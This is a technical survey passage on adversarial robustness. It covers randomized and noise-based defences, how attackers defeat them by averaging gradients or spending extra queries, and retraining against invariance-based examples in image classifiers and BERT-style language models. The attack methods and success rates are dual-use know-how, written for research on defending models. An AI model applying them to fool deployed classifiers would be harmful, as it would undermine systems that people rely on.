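The BaRT defence applies several random transformations in a random order. The original version has 25, of which the researchers used up to six, including blurring, swirling and deleting some of the image's frequencies. With an $L_\infty$ bound of 8/255 and a majority vote over 500 predictions, fine-tuning on transformed images raised accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%. Much of the protection disappeared before accuracy had largely recovered, so stopping fine-tuning early would not have preserved both.

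They also tested Gaussian noise on CIFAR-10 against a targeted attack, which tries to make the network output one particular class. The attack took 100 steps and averaged over 20 noisy copies at each step.

| Noise $\sigma$ | Accuracy before fine-tuning | Accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 23.4% | 83.6% | 52.1% | 63.1% |
| 0.25 | 14.7% | 77.9% | 1.1% | 29.5% |
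| 0.50 | 12.3% | 71.1% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| 1.00 | 10.1% | 56.7% | 0.0% | 12.3% |

Fine-tuning made the attack more successful at every noise level, but the protection it removed had little value, because an accuracy of 10.1% is no better than guessing among ten classes. Like the classifier that answers 7 to everything, a network that gives nearly every noisy image the same answer is hard to fool but misses real changes. Mohapatra and colleagues' results for networks trained on clean images suggest that this happened here. Noise can therefore change a network's answers while making them depend less on what the image shows.

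The fine-tuned networks also kept some protection. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the attack succeeded only 18.1% of the time on a network with 71.1% accuracy, whereas in the two-class problem, training and voting together remove the whole benefit. One likely reason is that noise training moves a real network's boundary away from the training images, as Ford and colleagues found. In the two-class problem, training can only move a single threshold, and the best threshold after voting is the original one. The argument that invariance undoes the defence therefore describes the effect of query-time noise better than it describes all the effects of noise training.

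A network can also become invariant without fine-tuning. The DiffPure defence adds noise to an image and then uses an image generator to remove it. Gao and colleagues expect the same trade-off here, because removing the noise restores the original input. They couldn't test this because attacking one batch of eight CIFAR-10 images took several hours on their hardware.

### Averaging over the randomness

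An attacker who has the network's weights can deal with the randomness directly. At each step, the attacker draws $m$ settings of the transformation, computes the gradient of the loss for each one, and follows the average:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\nabla_x\,\ell\big(f(t_{\theta_j}(x)),\,y\big).$$

This technique is called expectation over transformation. *Stochastic Security* (2020) explains that it works because the average output, $\mathbb{E}_\theta[f(t_\theta(x))]$, is a fixed function of $x$, even though each output $f(t_\theta(x))$ is random. An attacker who takes enough samples is therefore attacking a deterministic classifier. With $m$ samples, the random error in the average is proportional to $1/\sqrt m$, so 100 samples reduce it to a tenth of the error from a single sample.

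The defender can do little to prevent this. Users need stable answers, so a heavily randomised defence usually averages or votes over many predictions, which makes its answers stable for the attacker too. But testing with too few samples can make a defence look weaker than it is. An altered image might fool one random draw by luck, so *Stochastic Security* recommends checking it against an accurate estimate of the average prediction before counting the attack as a success.

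Many defences had so little randomness that attackers didn't need to average over several samples. Gao and colleagues repeated five published attacks with one sample per step, adjusting the number and size of the steps. The settings differ between rows, so results can be compared only within a row.

| Defence | Gradients computed, with averaging | Success | Gradients computed, one sample per step | Success |
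|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random cropping | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random rescaling and padding | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly zeroing internal values | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Keeping only the largest internal values | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test using noise | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The fourth defence isn't random, but Gao and colleagues included it because the earlier attack on it averaged over random points near the image.

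An attack with many small steps already does much of the averaging over random draws. Thirty small steps, each following the gradient from one draw, move the image about as far and in about the same direction as one large step that follows the average of thirty draws, as long as the gradient doesn't change much along the way. With more randomness, averaging several draws at each step starts to help. On an ImageNet network with Gaussian noise of $\sigma = 0.5$, a targeted attack with 1,000 steps of one draw each succeeded 34.8% of the time, compared with 40.3% for 100 steps of ten draws each.

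*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes from one of the defences it broke that randomness seldom helps without a principled reason for it. Randomized smoothing has such a reason, because its certificate holds even when the attacker knows the noise distribution and averages over it.

### When the attacker has few queries

Query-time noise is more useful against an attacker who can't see the weights and has to learn about the network by submitting images. Such an attacker often uses random search, making a small change to the image, comparing the scores before and after, and keeping the change if the correct class's score has fallen relative to the others.

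Suppose a proposed change lowers the true score by 0.01, but noise gives each reading a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two readings then has a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the attacker sees a drop only 56% of the time. Averaging 100 readings of each image raises this to 92%, but the comparison then takes 200 queries instead of two.

Two evaluations measured the effect of small Gaussian noise ($\sigma = 0.01$) on CIFAR-10. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) allowed 1,000 queries per image, and *Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) allowed 10,000. The table shows how often three attacks with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05 succeeded against a ResNet-18.

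| Attack | 1,000 queries, no noise | 1,000 queries, noise | 10,000 queries, no noise | 10,000 queries, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 99.4% | 80.5% | 100% | 89.8% |
| SignHunter | 99.0% | 66.5% | 100% | 73.7% |
| Bandit | 98.0% | 41.5% | 100% | 46.6% |

Protection depended heavily on the attack. Square, which tries random square patches, still succeeded on most images. Under an $L_2$ bound, noise cut Bandit's success rate from 82.7% to 11.6%, but an attack that changes only a few pixels succeeded slightly more often with noise (82.9%) than without it (79.8%). A defender therefore can't rely on a result from one attack. Both teams were promoting rival defences, which gave them a reason to look for weaknesses in input noise.

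Dashtbani and colleagues then let the Square attack average its readings over several queries at each step. With 1,000 steps, it succeeded on 56.8% of images using one query per step, 77.4% using five and 82.7% using ten. Ten queries per step can add up to 10,000 queries, and with that limit the ordinary attack, without averaging, succeeded on 89.8% of a different sample of images. Using the extra queries for more steps seems to have worked at least as well as averaging, which is consistent with Gao and colleagues' results for defences with little randomness.

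The exact rates are uncertain, though. With 1,000 queries and no averaging, Square succeeded on 80.5% of images in one paper and 56.8% in the other, even though the papers share an author and describe similar set-ups. Both teams also added the noise to existing networks instead of training networks to handle it, so their results don't show how much protection would remain after fine-tuning.

This protection lowers accuracy even when nobody is attacking. In Dashtbani and colleagues' tests, noise of 0.01 lowered the ResNet-18's accuracy by 0.8 percentage points, and noise of 0.02 lowered it by 3.4. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) contrast input noise, which can change the predicted class, with defences that alter only the reported scores and leave the class unchanged. They also note that a service can check its record of past queries for signs of an attack, which limits how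 many queries an attacker can make. Noise should be more useful under such a limit, because it raises the number of queries an attack needs. But Gao and colleagues warn that an attacker may be able to work out which transformation the service uses and then average over it on their own computer, without sending more queries.

### Ignoring noise and ignoring a change of label

A classifier can be invariant to noise without being excessively invariant, because the definition at the start of this section compares two predictions and doesn't involve the true label. In the two-class problem, the noise has no effect on the majority vote, but the vote still changes whenever $x$ changes sign. If the oracle is the sign of $x$, this classifier has no invariance examples. Every successful attack on it also changes the true label, so its robust accuracy of 59.4% counts correct responses as failures.

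The two kinds of invariance coincide when a transformation can change the true label. If $t_\theta$ turns a 3 into an 8 and the network gives both the same answer, the 8 is an invariance example, provided the change is within the bound. Transformations that are harmless individually can also change the label when combined. A network that is invariant to quarter turns of every image must be invariant to half turns, and a half turn changes a 6 into a 9.

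Taken literally, the definition is even stricter for additive noise. A series of small changes can turn any image into any other, so a network that ignored small noise at every image would have to give them all the same answer. Real networks learn to ignore noise mainly around their training images, which causes invariance examples only if the region where they ignore it extends past the true boundary.

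Query-time noise can also create invariance examples even if the model was never trained on it. In the second stage of the two-class problem, the noise has a mean of 1 but the threshold is still 0, so a majority vote would return the sign of $x + 1$. Moving $x$ from 0.5 to −0.5 changes the true label, but the vote stays positive. Noise with a mean of zero can also create invariance examples when a class occupies a small region, because the vote may never return that class. Defences that alter only the scores can't create or remove invariance examples, since they leave every predicted class unchanged.

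Query-time noise makes an attacker's search unreliable, but it doesn't stop an attack that involves no search. Tramèr and colleagues made their altered digits without querying any of the networks they tested, so the noise would not have interfered.

| | Noise in training | Noise at query time |
|---|---|---|
| When the program draws the noise | While setting the weights, usually afresh on each pass through the data | After training, each time someone submits an input |
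| What the noise changes | The weights, and therefore the predictions on clean inputs | The input that the network classifies, but not the weights |
| Which attacker it hinders | One looking for small worst-case changes, even with access to the weights, though protection is moderate | Mainly one who can't see the weights and has few queries |
| How it fails | The network becomes less accurate, or responds too weakly to real changes | The attacker averages or takes more steps, or the network learns to ignore the noise |
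| Whether it can create invariance examples | Yes, if flattening or false copied labels move the network's boundary past the true one | Yes, if the noise moves the usual or majority answer past the true boundary |

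## Retraining on examples whose label has changed

The most direct defence against invariance examples is to make some, give each its new label and add them to the training data. Adversarial training does much the same for sensitivity examples, but there the developer can copy the clean input's label. The new label for an invariance example has to come from people, a rule or another model.

### Labels from an algorithm and labels from people

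*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, a 2023 paper by Rauter and three colleagues, tested this kind of retraining on MNIST. They used the same network design as Mądry and colleagues, with two convolutional layers, which detect small local patterns, followed by a layer of 1,024 units and ten outputs. They trained one copy normally and another adversarially, with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.3. They then retrained both on 500 digits from the automated attack of Tramèr and colleagues, which moves a digit towards a closely aligned digit of another class.

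That attack often fails. In the earlier tests, people saw a new digit in only 21% to 55% of its results, so no fixed rule can label all the results correctly. Suppose the attack moves an 8 towards a 3. Labelling every result "3" mislabels those that still look like an 8, while labelling every result "8" mislabels those that now look like a 3 and teaches the network the invariance that retraining is supposed to remove.

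Rauter and colleagues describe the algorithm's label as "the label of the starting input", which could mean the original digit or the target digit. At the success rates above, using the target digit's label would give 45% to 79% of the examples a false or doubtful label, and using the original digit's label would mislabel 21% to 55%. Retraining the ordinary network with the algorithm's labels cut its accuracy on unaltered digits from 99.9% to 7.9%, which is worse than guessing. This suggests that the algorithm used the target's label, because an altered digit that still looks like an 8 would never be labelled "8" under that scheme.

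For comparison, ten people labelled the 500 digits, and the most common answer for each became its label. This should remove most of the false labels, but it also assigns a digit to images that people can't agree on, where the oracle would return $\bot$.

### Training in sequence and training on both at once

The researchers tested each network on unaltered digits, on 100 digits under an ordinary attack at 0.3, and on 100 digits that Tramèr and colleagues had altered by hand. The last column shows the percentage of hand-altered digits for which the network's label matched the label people gave.

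| Training | Unaltered digits | Withstands ordinary attack | Agrees on hand-altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits (algorithm's labels) | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Adversarial, then altered digits (algorithm's labels) | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Ordinary, then altered digits (people's labels) | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
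| Adversarial, then altered digits (people's labels) | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Ordinary, then both kinds at once (people's labels) | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training lowered the network's agreement with people from 80.0% to 57.9%, the same trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues found. Retraining that network on human-labelled digits recovered about nine points of agreement but reduced its resistance to ordinary attacks by 37 points, probably because the second round of training included no such attacks to maintain what the network had learned in the first.

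Training on both kinds of example at once worked better. In every round, the network trained on 1,000 freshly attacked digits and the same 500 altered ones. Compared with adversarial training alone, this lowered resistance to ordinary attacks by about ten points and raised agreement with people by 13 points.

But no retrained network matched human labels as often as the ordinary network. Retraining the ordinary network on human-labelled invariance examples didn't even improve its score on invariance examples. In these experiments, the extra data only repaired part of the damage from adversarial training.

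The agreement scores probably also look better than they should. If the 100 test digits are the 50 that Tramèr and colleagues altered at each of two bounds, people saw a new digit in about 57 of them. A network that ignored every edit could then score up to 43%, and the adversarially trained network's 57.9% isn't far above that. (Several scores in the table aren't whole percentages, although both robustness tests used 100 images. The paper doesn't explain this.)

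To compare the networks on a single scale, Rauter and colleagues let $\psi$ be the share of invariance examples among the attacks that a network faces after training, and define

$$\text{combined robustness} = \psi\cdot\text{agreement} + (1-\psi)\cdot\text{resistance to ordinary attacks}.$$

The network trained on both kinds of example scores highest when $\psi$ is between 0.430 and 0.898. Below that range adversarial training alone is better, and above it ordinary training is. The lead is largest, at about 8.5 points, when 80% of the attacks are invariance examples. When half the attacks are of each kind, training on both scores 75.0%, adversarial training 73.4% and ordinary training 40.0%, but a lead of 1.6 points means little with 100 images per test. These figures don't show which mix of training data is best, because the researchers trained on only one mix.

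The scores also fluctuated during training. After 923 rounds, the network withstood 87% of ordinary attacks and agreed with people on 76% of the altered digits. The researchers suggest stopping early to keep such gains. But picking the round with the best test scores favours lucky rounds, so a fair comparison would use separate images to decide when to stop.

### Synonyms and antonyms

A dictionary can supply edits that are likely to reverse a text's meaning. In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) studied both failures in BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that developers fine-tune for particular tasks. They call sensitivity examples "fickle" and invariance examples "obstinate". Their sensitivity attack replaces any number of words with near-synonyms and succeeds if the model's answer changes. Their invariance attack makes one meaning-reversing edit, replacing a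 single word with its antonym, and succeeds if the answer stays the same.

In one task, the model classifies whether two questions from the website Quora are duplicates. BERT was 92% confident that "What's the difference between analog and digital system?" and "What's the main difference between digital and analog?" were duplicates. When "digital" became "digitized" in the first question, BERT was 92% confident that they weren't. When "difference" became "sameness" instead, BERT still classified the questions as duplicates, with 98% confidence.

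The other main task is natural language inference, which uses the MNLI dataset. The model is given two statements and classifies whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

Chen and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa with SAFER, an existing defence that swaps words for random synonyms at every training step and keeps the original label. This is noise-augmented training with word swaps instead of Gaussian noise. On MNLI, SAFER cut the success rate of synonym attacks on BERT from 36.6% to 10.6% but raised that of antonym attacks from 57.5% to 63.3%. For RoBERTa, the success rate of antonym attacks rose from 55.9% to 67.2%. It also rose by five or six points for both models on the Quora task, and rose on two further datasets. Smaller training batches made synonym attacks less successful and antonym attacks more successful.

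A2T, a defence that searches for damaging synonym swaps and trains on those, didn't have this effect. Compared with ordinary training, it changed the antonym success rate by less than two points in three of the four combinations of model and task, and lowered it by almost nine in the fourth. So the random method increased invariance failures more than the worst-case search did, though random noise should be the safer of the two on images. The difference may come from how much invariance each defence produced, since synonym attacks on BERT still succeeded 21.7% of the time on MNLI after A2T, about twice as often as after SAFER.

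### Separating sentences with opposite meanings

Balanced Adversarial Training adds a contrastive loss, which pulls some pairs of inputs together in the model's internal representation and pushes others apart. For each training sentence $x$ with label $y$, it makes a version $x_s$ with random synonyms and a version $x_a$ with an antonym. Let $d$ be the distance between two sentences' representations, which runs from 0 to 1. The method has two variants:

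$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{pairwise:}\quad & -\log p(y\mid x) + \alpha\, d(x,x_s) + \beta\,\max\big(0,\ m-d(x,x_a)\big)\\[4pt]
\text{triplet:}\quad & -\log p(y\mid x) + \lambda\,\max\big(0,\ d(x,x_s)+m-d(x,x_a)\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

Both variants start with ordinary cross-entropy on the original sentence. The pairwise variant treats the two distances separately, while the triplet variant requires the antonym version to be further from the original than the synonym version is, by a margin $m$. Suppose $m = 1$, the value that worked best, and the distances are 0.1 for the synonym version and 0.2 for the antonym version. The triplet term is then $0.1 + 1 - 0.2 = 0.9$. If training increases the antonym version's distance to 0.8, the term falls to 0.3.

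Neither variant gives the antonym version a label of its own, so the method assumes only that the label has changed, not what the new label is.

The table gives the attacks' success rates against BERT, so lower is better.

| Training | MNLI, antonym | MNLI, synonym | Quora, antonym | Quora, synonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 57.5% | 36.6% | 44.9% | 21.2% |
| A2T | 56.5% | 21.7% | 36.3% | 14.7% |
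| SAFER | 63.3% | 10.6% | 50.1% | 4.8% |
| Balanced, pairwise | 35.5% | 26.7% | 22.5% | 16.0% |
| Balanced, triplet | 34.3% | 25.7% | 16.2% | 15.7% |

Unlike retraining on digits, this method improved on ordinary training for both kinds of attack, and accuracy on the original sentences stayed within one percentage point. The results for RoBERTa were similar. On the Quora task, the triplet variant reduced the success rate of antonym attacks from 40.5% to 13.0%. Some trade-off remains, because the method protected much less against synonym attacks than SAFER did.

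This is real protection only to the extent that the antonyms changed the true labels, which Chen and colleagues assume without asking people to check. In their own counterexample, the sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies that we should do something outdoors, even if "great" becomes "bad". A model that keeps its answer is right, but the attack still counts as a success. The attack may favour such cases, because it looks for a swap that leaves the model's answer unchanged.

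A perfect model would therefore not reduce the antonym success rate to zero, and some of the rise under SAFER could be correct answers. The contrastive loss has the same weakness, since it pushes the two weather sentences apart even though they have the same label. The scoring is also lenient on MNLI, where any change of answer counts as defeating the attack, even a change from "follows" to "contradicts" when the right answer is "neither".

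### The cost and reliability of new labels

Tramèr and colleagues report that their attack took minutes of computing per digit. Labelling 500 digits took 5,000 judgements if all ten people labelled every one. At that rate, making and labelling one altered copy of each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take 600,000 judgements and, at one minute per digit, about 1,000 hours of computing. A developer would have to do this only once, because the altered digits don't depend on the network, whereas adversarial training has to find new attacks as the network changes.

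Many of those judgements would be about edits that failed to change the label. If the attack succeeded as often for Rauter and colleagues as it had before, only 105 to 275 of their 500 digits had a new label. The network had already learned from 60,000 ordinary images, so these digits may have been too few for retraining to have much effect.

Antonyms are easy to look up, so researchers can make an altered version of every training sentence that contains a suitable word. But the approach only suits tasks in which replacing a word with its antonym usually changes the answer. When Chen and colleagues attacked the models with antonyms, they left out MNLI pairs labelled "neither" and questions that weren't duplicates, because an antonym would seldom change those labels, for example by turning two unrelated questions into duplicates.

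*Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals* (2023) trains an auxiliary classifier on human-labelled examples, then uses it to label a larger set of generated edits. The method depends on this classifier correctly identifying which edits change the label, but it still worked well when the researchers left one type of edit, such as negation, out of the classifier's training.

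A large language model could also do the labelling, but its judgement may not match a person's. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (Li, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on robot instructions in which a language model approved 240 rewordings as equivalent to the originals. One of the researchers, who didn't know the type of each rewording, judged that 78 of them (32%) changed the task. This is only one person's judgement, but it suggests that false labels can be common even after an automated check.

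### Edits that the training data did not contain

Rauter and colleagues trained on digits edited by an algorithm and tested on digits edited by a person, so they measured whether protection carries over from one kind of edit to the other. It didn't for the ordinary network, whose agreement fell from 80.0% to 77.9%. They give no score for new digits from the same algorithm, so we can't tell whether the network failed to learn from the 500 digits or learned something specific to them.

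Balanced Adversarial Training was tested under easier conditions, because the training and the attack used antonyms from the same dictionary. Chen and colleagues also tried attacks that add or remove negation, such as changing "I can do it" to "I can't do it", but only on models trained with SAFER. As training went on, these attacks succeeded more often on the Quora task but showed no clear trend on MNLI. These results don't show whether the contrastive loss would help with negation.

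Other research on text gives reason to doubt that it would. *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?* (2020) simulated a model that relies on a weak clue and is then trained on counterexamples to that clue. The model improved on inputs resembling the counterexamples but seldom learned to rely on the stronger feature that determined the answer. With fewer than 100,000 counterexamples, it still failed on inputs that contained only the stronger feature.

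*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) argues that a model learns only the features changed by the edits in its training data. A model trained on edits that add negations could therefore miss a change from "all" to "some". The 2023 paper on generated edits reaches a similar conclusion from its own tests, and recommends including many types of edit. For digits, this would mean altering strokes in many different ways and having people label the results of each.

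### Later models trained to ignore rewording

Language models can miss small changes of meaning for reasons unrelated to training for invariance. In *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, Ismailov and Asanova (2025) changed single words in programming problems, such as "max" to "min", and found that only 54% of the models' answers reflected the change. They attribute this to models reusing familiar solutions. Hiding a descriptive function name made the models adapt more often. The result therefore isn't evidence about the defences discussed here.

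Training for invariance clearly caused the failure in one medical model. In *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) studied MedGemma-4B, which answers questions about chest X-rays. Rewording changed its answer 14.6% of the time on a set of 158 yes-or-no questions. When they trained it only to give the same answer to both versions of a question, it learned to answer "Yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to chance. Jacobsen and colleagues had described this constant classifier as an extreme case in 2019.

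Adding the correct answers to the loss prevented the collapse. The share of changed answers then fell to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a drop that could be chance. Training on the correct answers keeps the model from always answering "Yes", but it could still leave smaller failures. The tests used only rewordings with the same meaning, so they don't measure whether the model changes its answer when an edit reverses the correct one, such as asking whether the lungs are clear instead of whether they contain fluid.

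Li and colleagues included a test for excessive invariance in their study of OpenVLA, a model that converts a camera image and a written instruction into robot movements. They used ten simulated tasks, each with one fixed instruction. Rewording the instructions cut the model's success rate from 85.6% to 47.6%. They then retrained it on 210 phrasings of the ten instructions, keeping the correct movements, and it succeeded 83.6% of the time on reworded instructions, including phrasings absent from the training data. A control model given the same amount of extra training on only the original instructions reached 50.8% on the first set of rewordings.

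To check that the retrained model still used the instruction, they gave it the instruction for a different task. It performed the original task anyway in 2.8% of attempts, compared with 2.4% before retraining. The ten instructions describe the same objects and differ only in which bowl the robot should pick up, so a fairly small change in wording was enough to change what the robot did.

This probably worked because of the training data, which contained many phrasings of each task but also nine similar instructions that called for different movements. A model that ignored the differences between those instructions would have failed in training. The 500 altered digits were meant to provide the same kind of contrast for images. However, OpenVLA's test used only instructions from the ten training tasks, so it doesn't show how the model would respond if a small edit turned an instruction into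 a new task.

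## Replacing a fixed distance with an estimate of what matters

People's labels are the best guide to which changes matter, but collecting them for every altered image costs too much. Jacobsen and colleagues' loss avoids this cost but needs an invertible network, and Avrutskiy's derivative matching needs a differentiable oracle. Other researchers use ordinary networks and have a program estimate which changes matter. Tramèr and colleagues proved that a perfect estimate would amount to a perfect classifier, so these methods must use an imperfect one. They can still help, provided the estimate doesn't fail on the same changes as the network it is meant to correct.

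### Measuring distance inside a neural network

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) compares two images by the values they produce inside a neural network instead of by their pixels. If $\phi(x)$ is the list of internal values from all the network's layers, scaled so that large layers don't dominate, the distance is

$$d(x,\tilde x) = \lVert \phi(x)-\phi(\tilde x)\rVert_2 .$$

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, used this distance as the limit in adversarial training. They searched for the most damaging image $\tilde x$ with $d(x,\tilde x)\le\varepsilon$ and trained the network to give it the original label. On ImageNet-100, they tested the network against five attacks, including small pixel changes, spatial distortions and recolouring, and counted an image as correct only if the network withstood all five. Their network, which hadn't been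 trained on any of these attacks, scored 32.5%, compared with 12.3% after $L_2$ adversarial training and 0.5% after $L_\infty$ training.

They also asked people online how noticeable seven kinds of adversarial change were, and LPIPS matched their answers well. Visibility is a cautious criterion, because a change that nobody can see can't alter the true label. But the study doesn't show that LPIPS can separate visible changes that alter the label from those that don't. All five attacks try to change the prediction, so the 32.5% figure doesn't measure excessive invariance.

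Laidlaw and colleagues computed the distance using either the network under attack or a separate one. Using the same network has a clear weakness. Suppose someone redraws a 3 as a 5 and the network's internal values barely change. The distance is then close to zero, so the redrawn digit is well within the limit. But the network's loss barely changes either, so a search for images that raise the loss would not favor this one, and training would not correct the network's failure to detect the change.

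A separate network may not have that blind spot, but it has others. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) notes that small adversarial changes can fool both LPIPS and DreamSim, a newer distance fine-tuned on human judgements of similarity. The paper proposes computing distances with adversarially trained versions of CLIP instead. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) uses LPIPS only as a measurement, and cautions that a lower distance doesn't establish that a change is invisible to people.

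### Letting the network's prediction adjust the label

In *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022), Addepalli, Jain and colleagues wanted CIFAR-10 networks to withstand changes of up to 16/255 instead of the usual 8/255. At 16/255, some attacked images look unchanged and others start to resemble another class. One attacked frog in the paper looks partly like a deer, but ordinary adversarial training would still label it "frog". Raising the training bound from 8/255 to 16/255 cut a standard adversarially trained network's accuracy on clean images from 81.1% to 64.9%.

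Their method, Oracle-Aligned Adversarial Training, needs to tell the two kinds of image apart without asking anyone. It does this by generating each kind with a different attack:

- **Images whose label probably changes.** When an attack makes large changes to fool an adversarially trained network, the result often looks like another class. The method treats these images as label-changing and uses the network's own prediction as a stand-in for a person's answer.
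- **Images whose label probably stays the same.** A second attack raises the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance small. It maximises $\ell(p(x+\delta),y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{LPIPS}(x,x+\delta)$, where $p$ is the network's list of class probabilities and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the distance.

The training bound starts at 4/255 and rises to 16/255. For the first three quarters of training, while the bound is at most 12/255, every attacked image has to keep the clean image's prediction. After that, training alternates between the two attacks. The loss is always

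$$\ell(p(x),y) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(x+\tilde\delta)\,\Vert\,t\big),$$

where KL measures how far the prediction for the attacked image is from a target $t$. When the label has probably stayed the same, the target is $p(x)$, the prediction for the clean image. When it has probably changed, the target becomes

$$t = \alpha\,p(x) + (1-\alpha)\,p(x+\hat\delta).$$

Here $\hat\delta$ is the attack at a bound of 16/255 or more, and $\tilde\delta$ is the same attack cut back to the current bound. Suppose the network gives the clean picture a 90% probability of being a frog and 10% of being a deer, and these probabilities become 30% and 70% after the larger attack. With $\alpha=0.5$, the target is 60% frog and 40% deer, so training no longer pushes the network to classify the altered picture as a frog with near certainty.

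Addepalli and colleagues compared their method mainly with AWP, a strong form of adversarial training that also perturbs the network's weights. On a ResNet-18, accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 49.9% with AWP and 50.9% with their method. At 16/255 they mostly used two attacks that don't follow gradients, because they found that these seldom make an image look like another class. Accuracy under these attacks rose from 27.2% to 29.6%. On a larger network, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 58.0% at 8/255 and from 30.9% to 35.3% at 16/255, with almost no change on clean images. The method also outperformed AWP on CIFAR-100, photographs of house numbers and Imagenette.

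But most of the improvement at 16/255 doesn't come from the two estimates. The researchers also trained a version without the LPIPS term and with $\alpha=1$, so that every attacked image had to keep the clean prediction. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under a gradient-based attack in the middle two columns and under Square in the last.

| Training | Clean images | Attack at 8/255 | Attack at 16/255 | Square at 16/255 |
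|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training at 16/255 | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% | 32.3% |
| AWP at 8/255 | 80.5% | 50.1% | 19.7% | 28.5% |
| Oracle-aligned, without either estimate | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% | 32.0% |
| Oracle-aligned, complete | 80.2% | 51.4% | 22.7% | 31.2% |

Without the estimates, the method beat AWP by even more at 16/255. Adding them raised accuracy on clean images by three points and accuracy at 8/255 by about one, but lowered accuracy under the gradient-based attack at 16/255 by two. The network could have become less robust, or it could have correctly changed its answer when the attack turned a frog into a deer. The test doesn't distinguish between these explanations because it scores every attacked image against the original label. The main experiments include no invariance examples labelled by people.

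Some indirect evidence suggests that the method responds to the right images. In the images Addepalli and colleagues inspected, attacks changed the apparent class more easily when the original had low contrast. The method's advantage over AWP was larger on high-contrast images, whose true labels are less likely to change under attack.

The first assumption, that a network's changed prediction can stand in for a person's answer, is easier to check. Bartoldson and colleagues found that most people shared the network's mistake on only about 11% of the CIFAR-10 images that fooled it at 8/255. For the rest, the network's prediction would have been a poor substitute for a person's. It should be a better substitute at 16/255 and above, where attacks change the picture more, but nobody seems to have measured this. Keeping the clean prediction for every attack up to 12/255 is also doubtful, since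 some images in the same study had already changed class at 8/255.

The network's prediction is least useful for correcting excessive invariance. If the network still outputs "frog" for a picture that people now see as a deer, both parts of the target are "frog", and training reinforces the mistake. The adjusted target can help only when the network already responds to the change. It also includes part of the error when the network wrongly switches to "deer" for a picture that people still see as a frog.

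LPIPS has a similar problem. Addepalli and colleagues found that AlexNet, an older network often used to compute it, couldn't separate the two kinds of attacked image, but an adversarially trained network could. They therefore compute the distance with a running average of the network they are training. Using a different robust network might not make the estimate much more independent. Tausani and colleagues also ran their search for images that preserve a single output on an $L_\infty$-trained ResNet-50. When the search worked on deeper layers, other $L_\infty$-trained networks kept recognising these images, whereas ordinary networks did worse. This suggests that $L_\infty$-trained networks are insensitive to similar changes, even when their architectures differ.

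### Learning which examples belong together

Metric learning trains a network to place similar examples close together in its internal representation and different ones far apart. Ovalle, Czyzycki and Hsieh (2022), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness to Sensitivity and Invariance Attacks with Deep Metric Learning*, applied it to both kinds of attack on MNIST. They measure the distance between two representations $a$ and $b$ by the angle between them:

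$$D(a,b)=1-\frac{|a\cdot b|}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}.$$

Write $T(x,u,v)$ for a triplet term like the one in Balanced Adversarial Training, which pulls $x$ towards $u$ and away from $v$. The full loss is

$$\ell(f(x),y)+\lambda_1T(x,x_s,x_n)+\lambda_2T(x,x_i,x_n)+\lambda_3L_{\text{norm}}.$$

Here $x_s$ comes from a sensitivity attack, $x_i$ from an invariance attack, $x_n$ is an image from another class, and $L_{\text{norm}}$ keeps the representations from growing too large. The paper describes the approach as optimal transport, which means finding the most efficient way to move one collection of points onto another. But its loss compares only three images at a time and doesn't include a transport calculation.

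For every MNIST image, the researchers made one altered digit with a sensitivity attack, using a single gradient step, and one with an invariance attack, using Tramèr and colleagues' method. The table gives accuracy averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity attack | Invariance attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.02% | 98.95% | 85.67% |
| With the sensitivity term | 99.38% | 99.17% | 82.49% |
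| With both terms | 99.09% | 98.98% | 87.80% |

Ovalle and colleagues conclude that the invariance term improves both kinds of robustness and call the results preliminary. The gain on sensitivity attacks is 0.03 percentage points, or three digits in 10,000. A single-step attack is also a weak test, since the multi-step attacks that Mądry and colleagues introduced usually do more damage.

The gain of 2.1 points on invariance attacks is larger, but it's unclear what it measures, because the paper doesn't mention human labels. This attack often leaves the true label unchanged, so neither the original label nor the target's label can be right for all the altered digits. If the scores use the original label, a higher score is worse, because it means the network ignored more of the changes.

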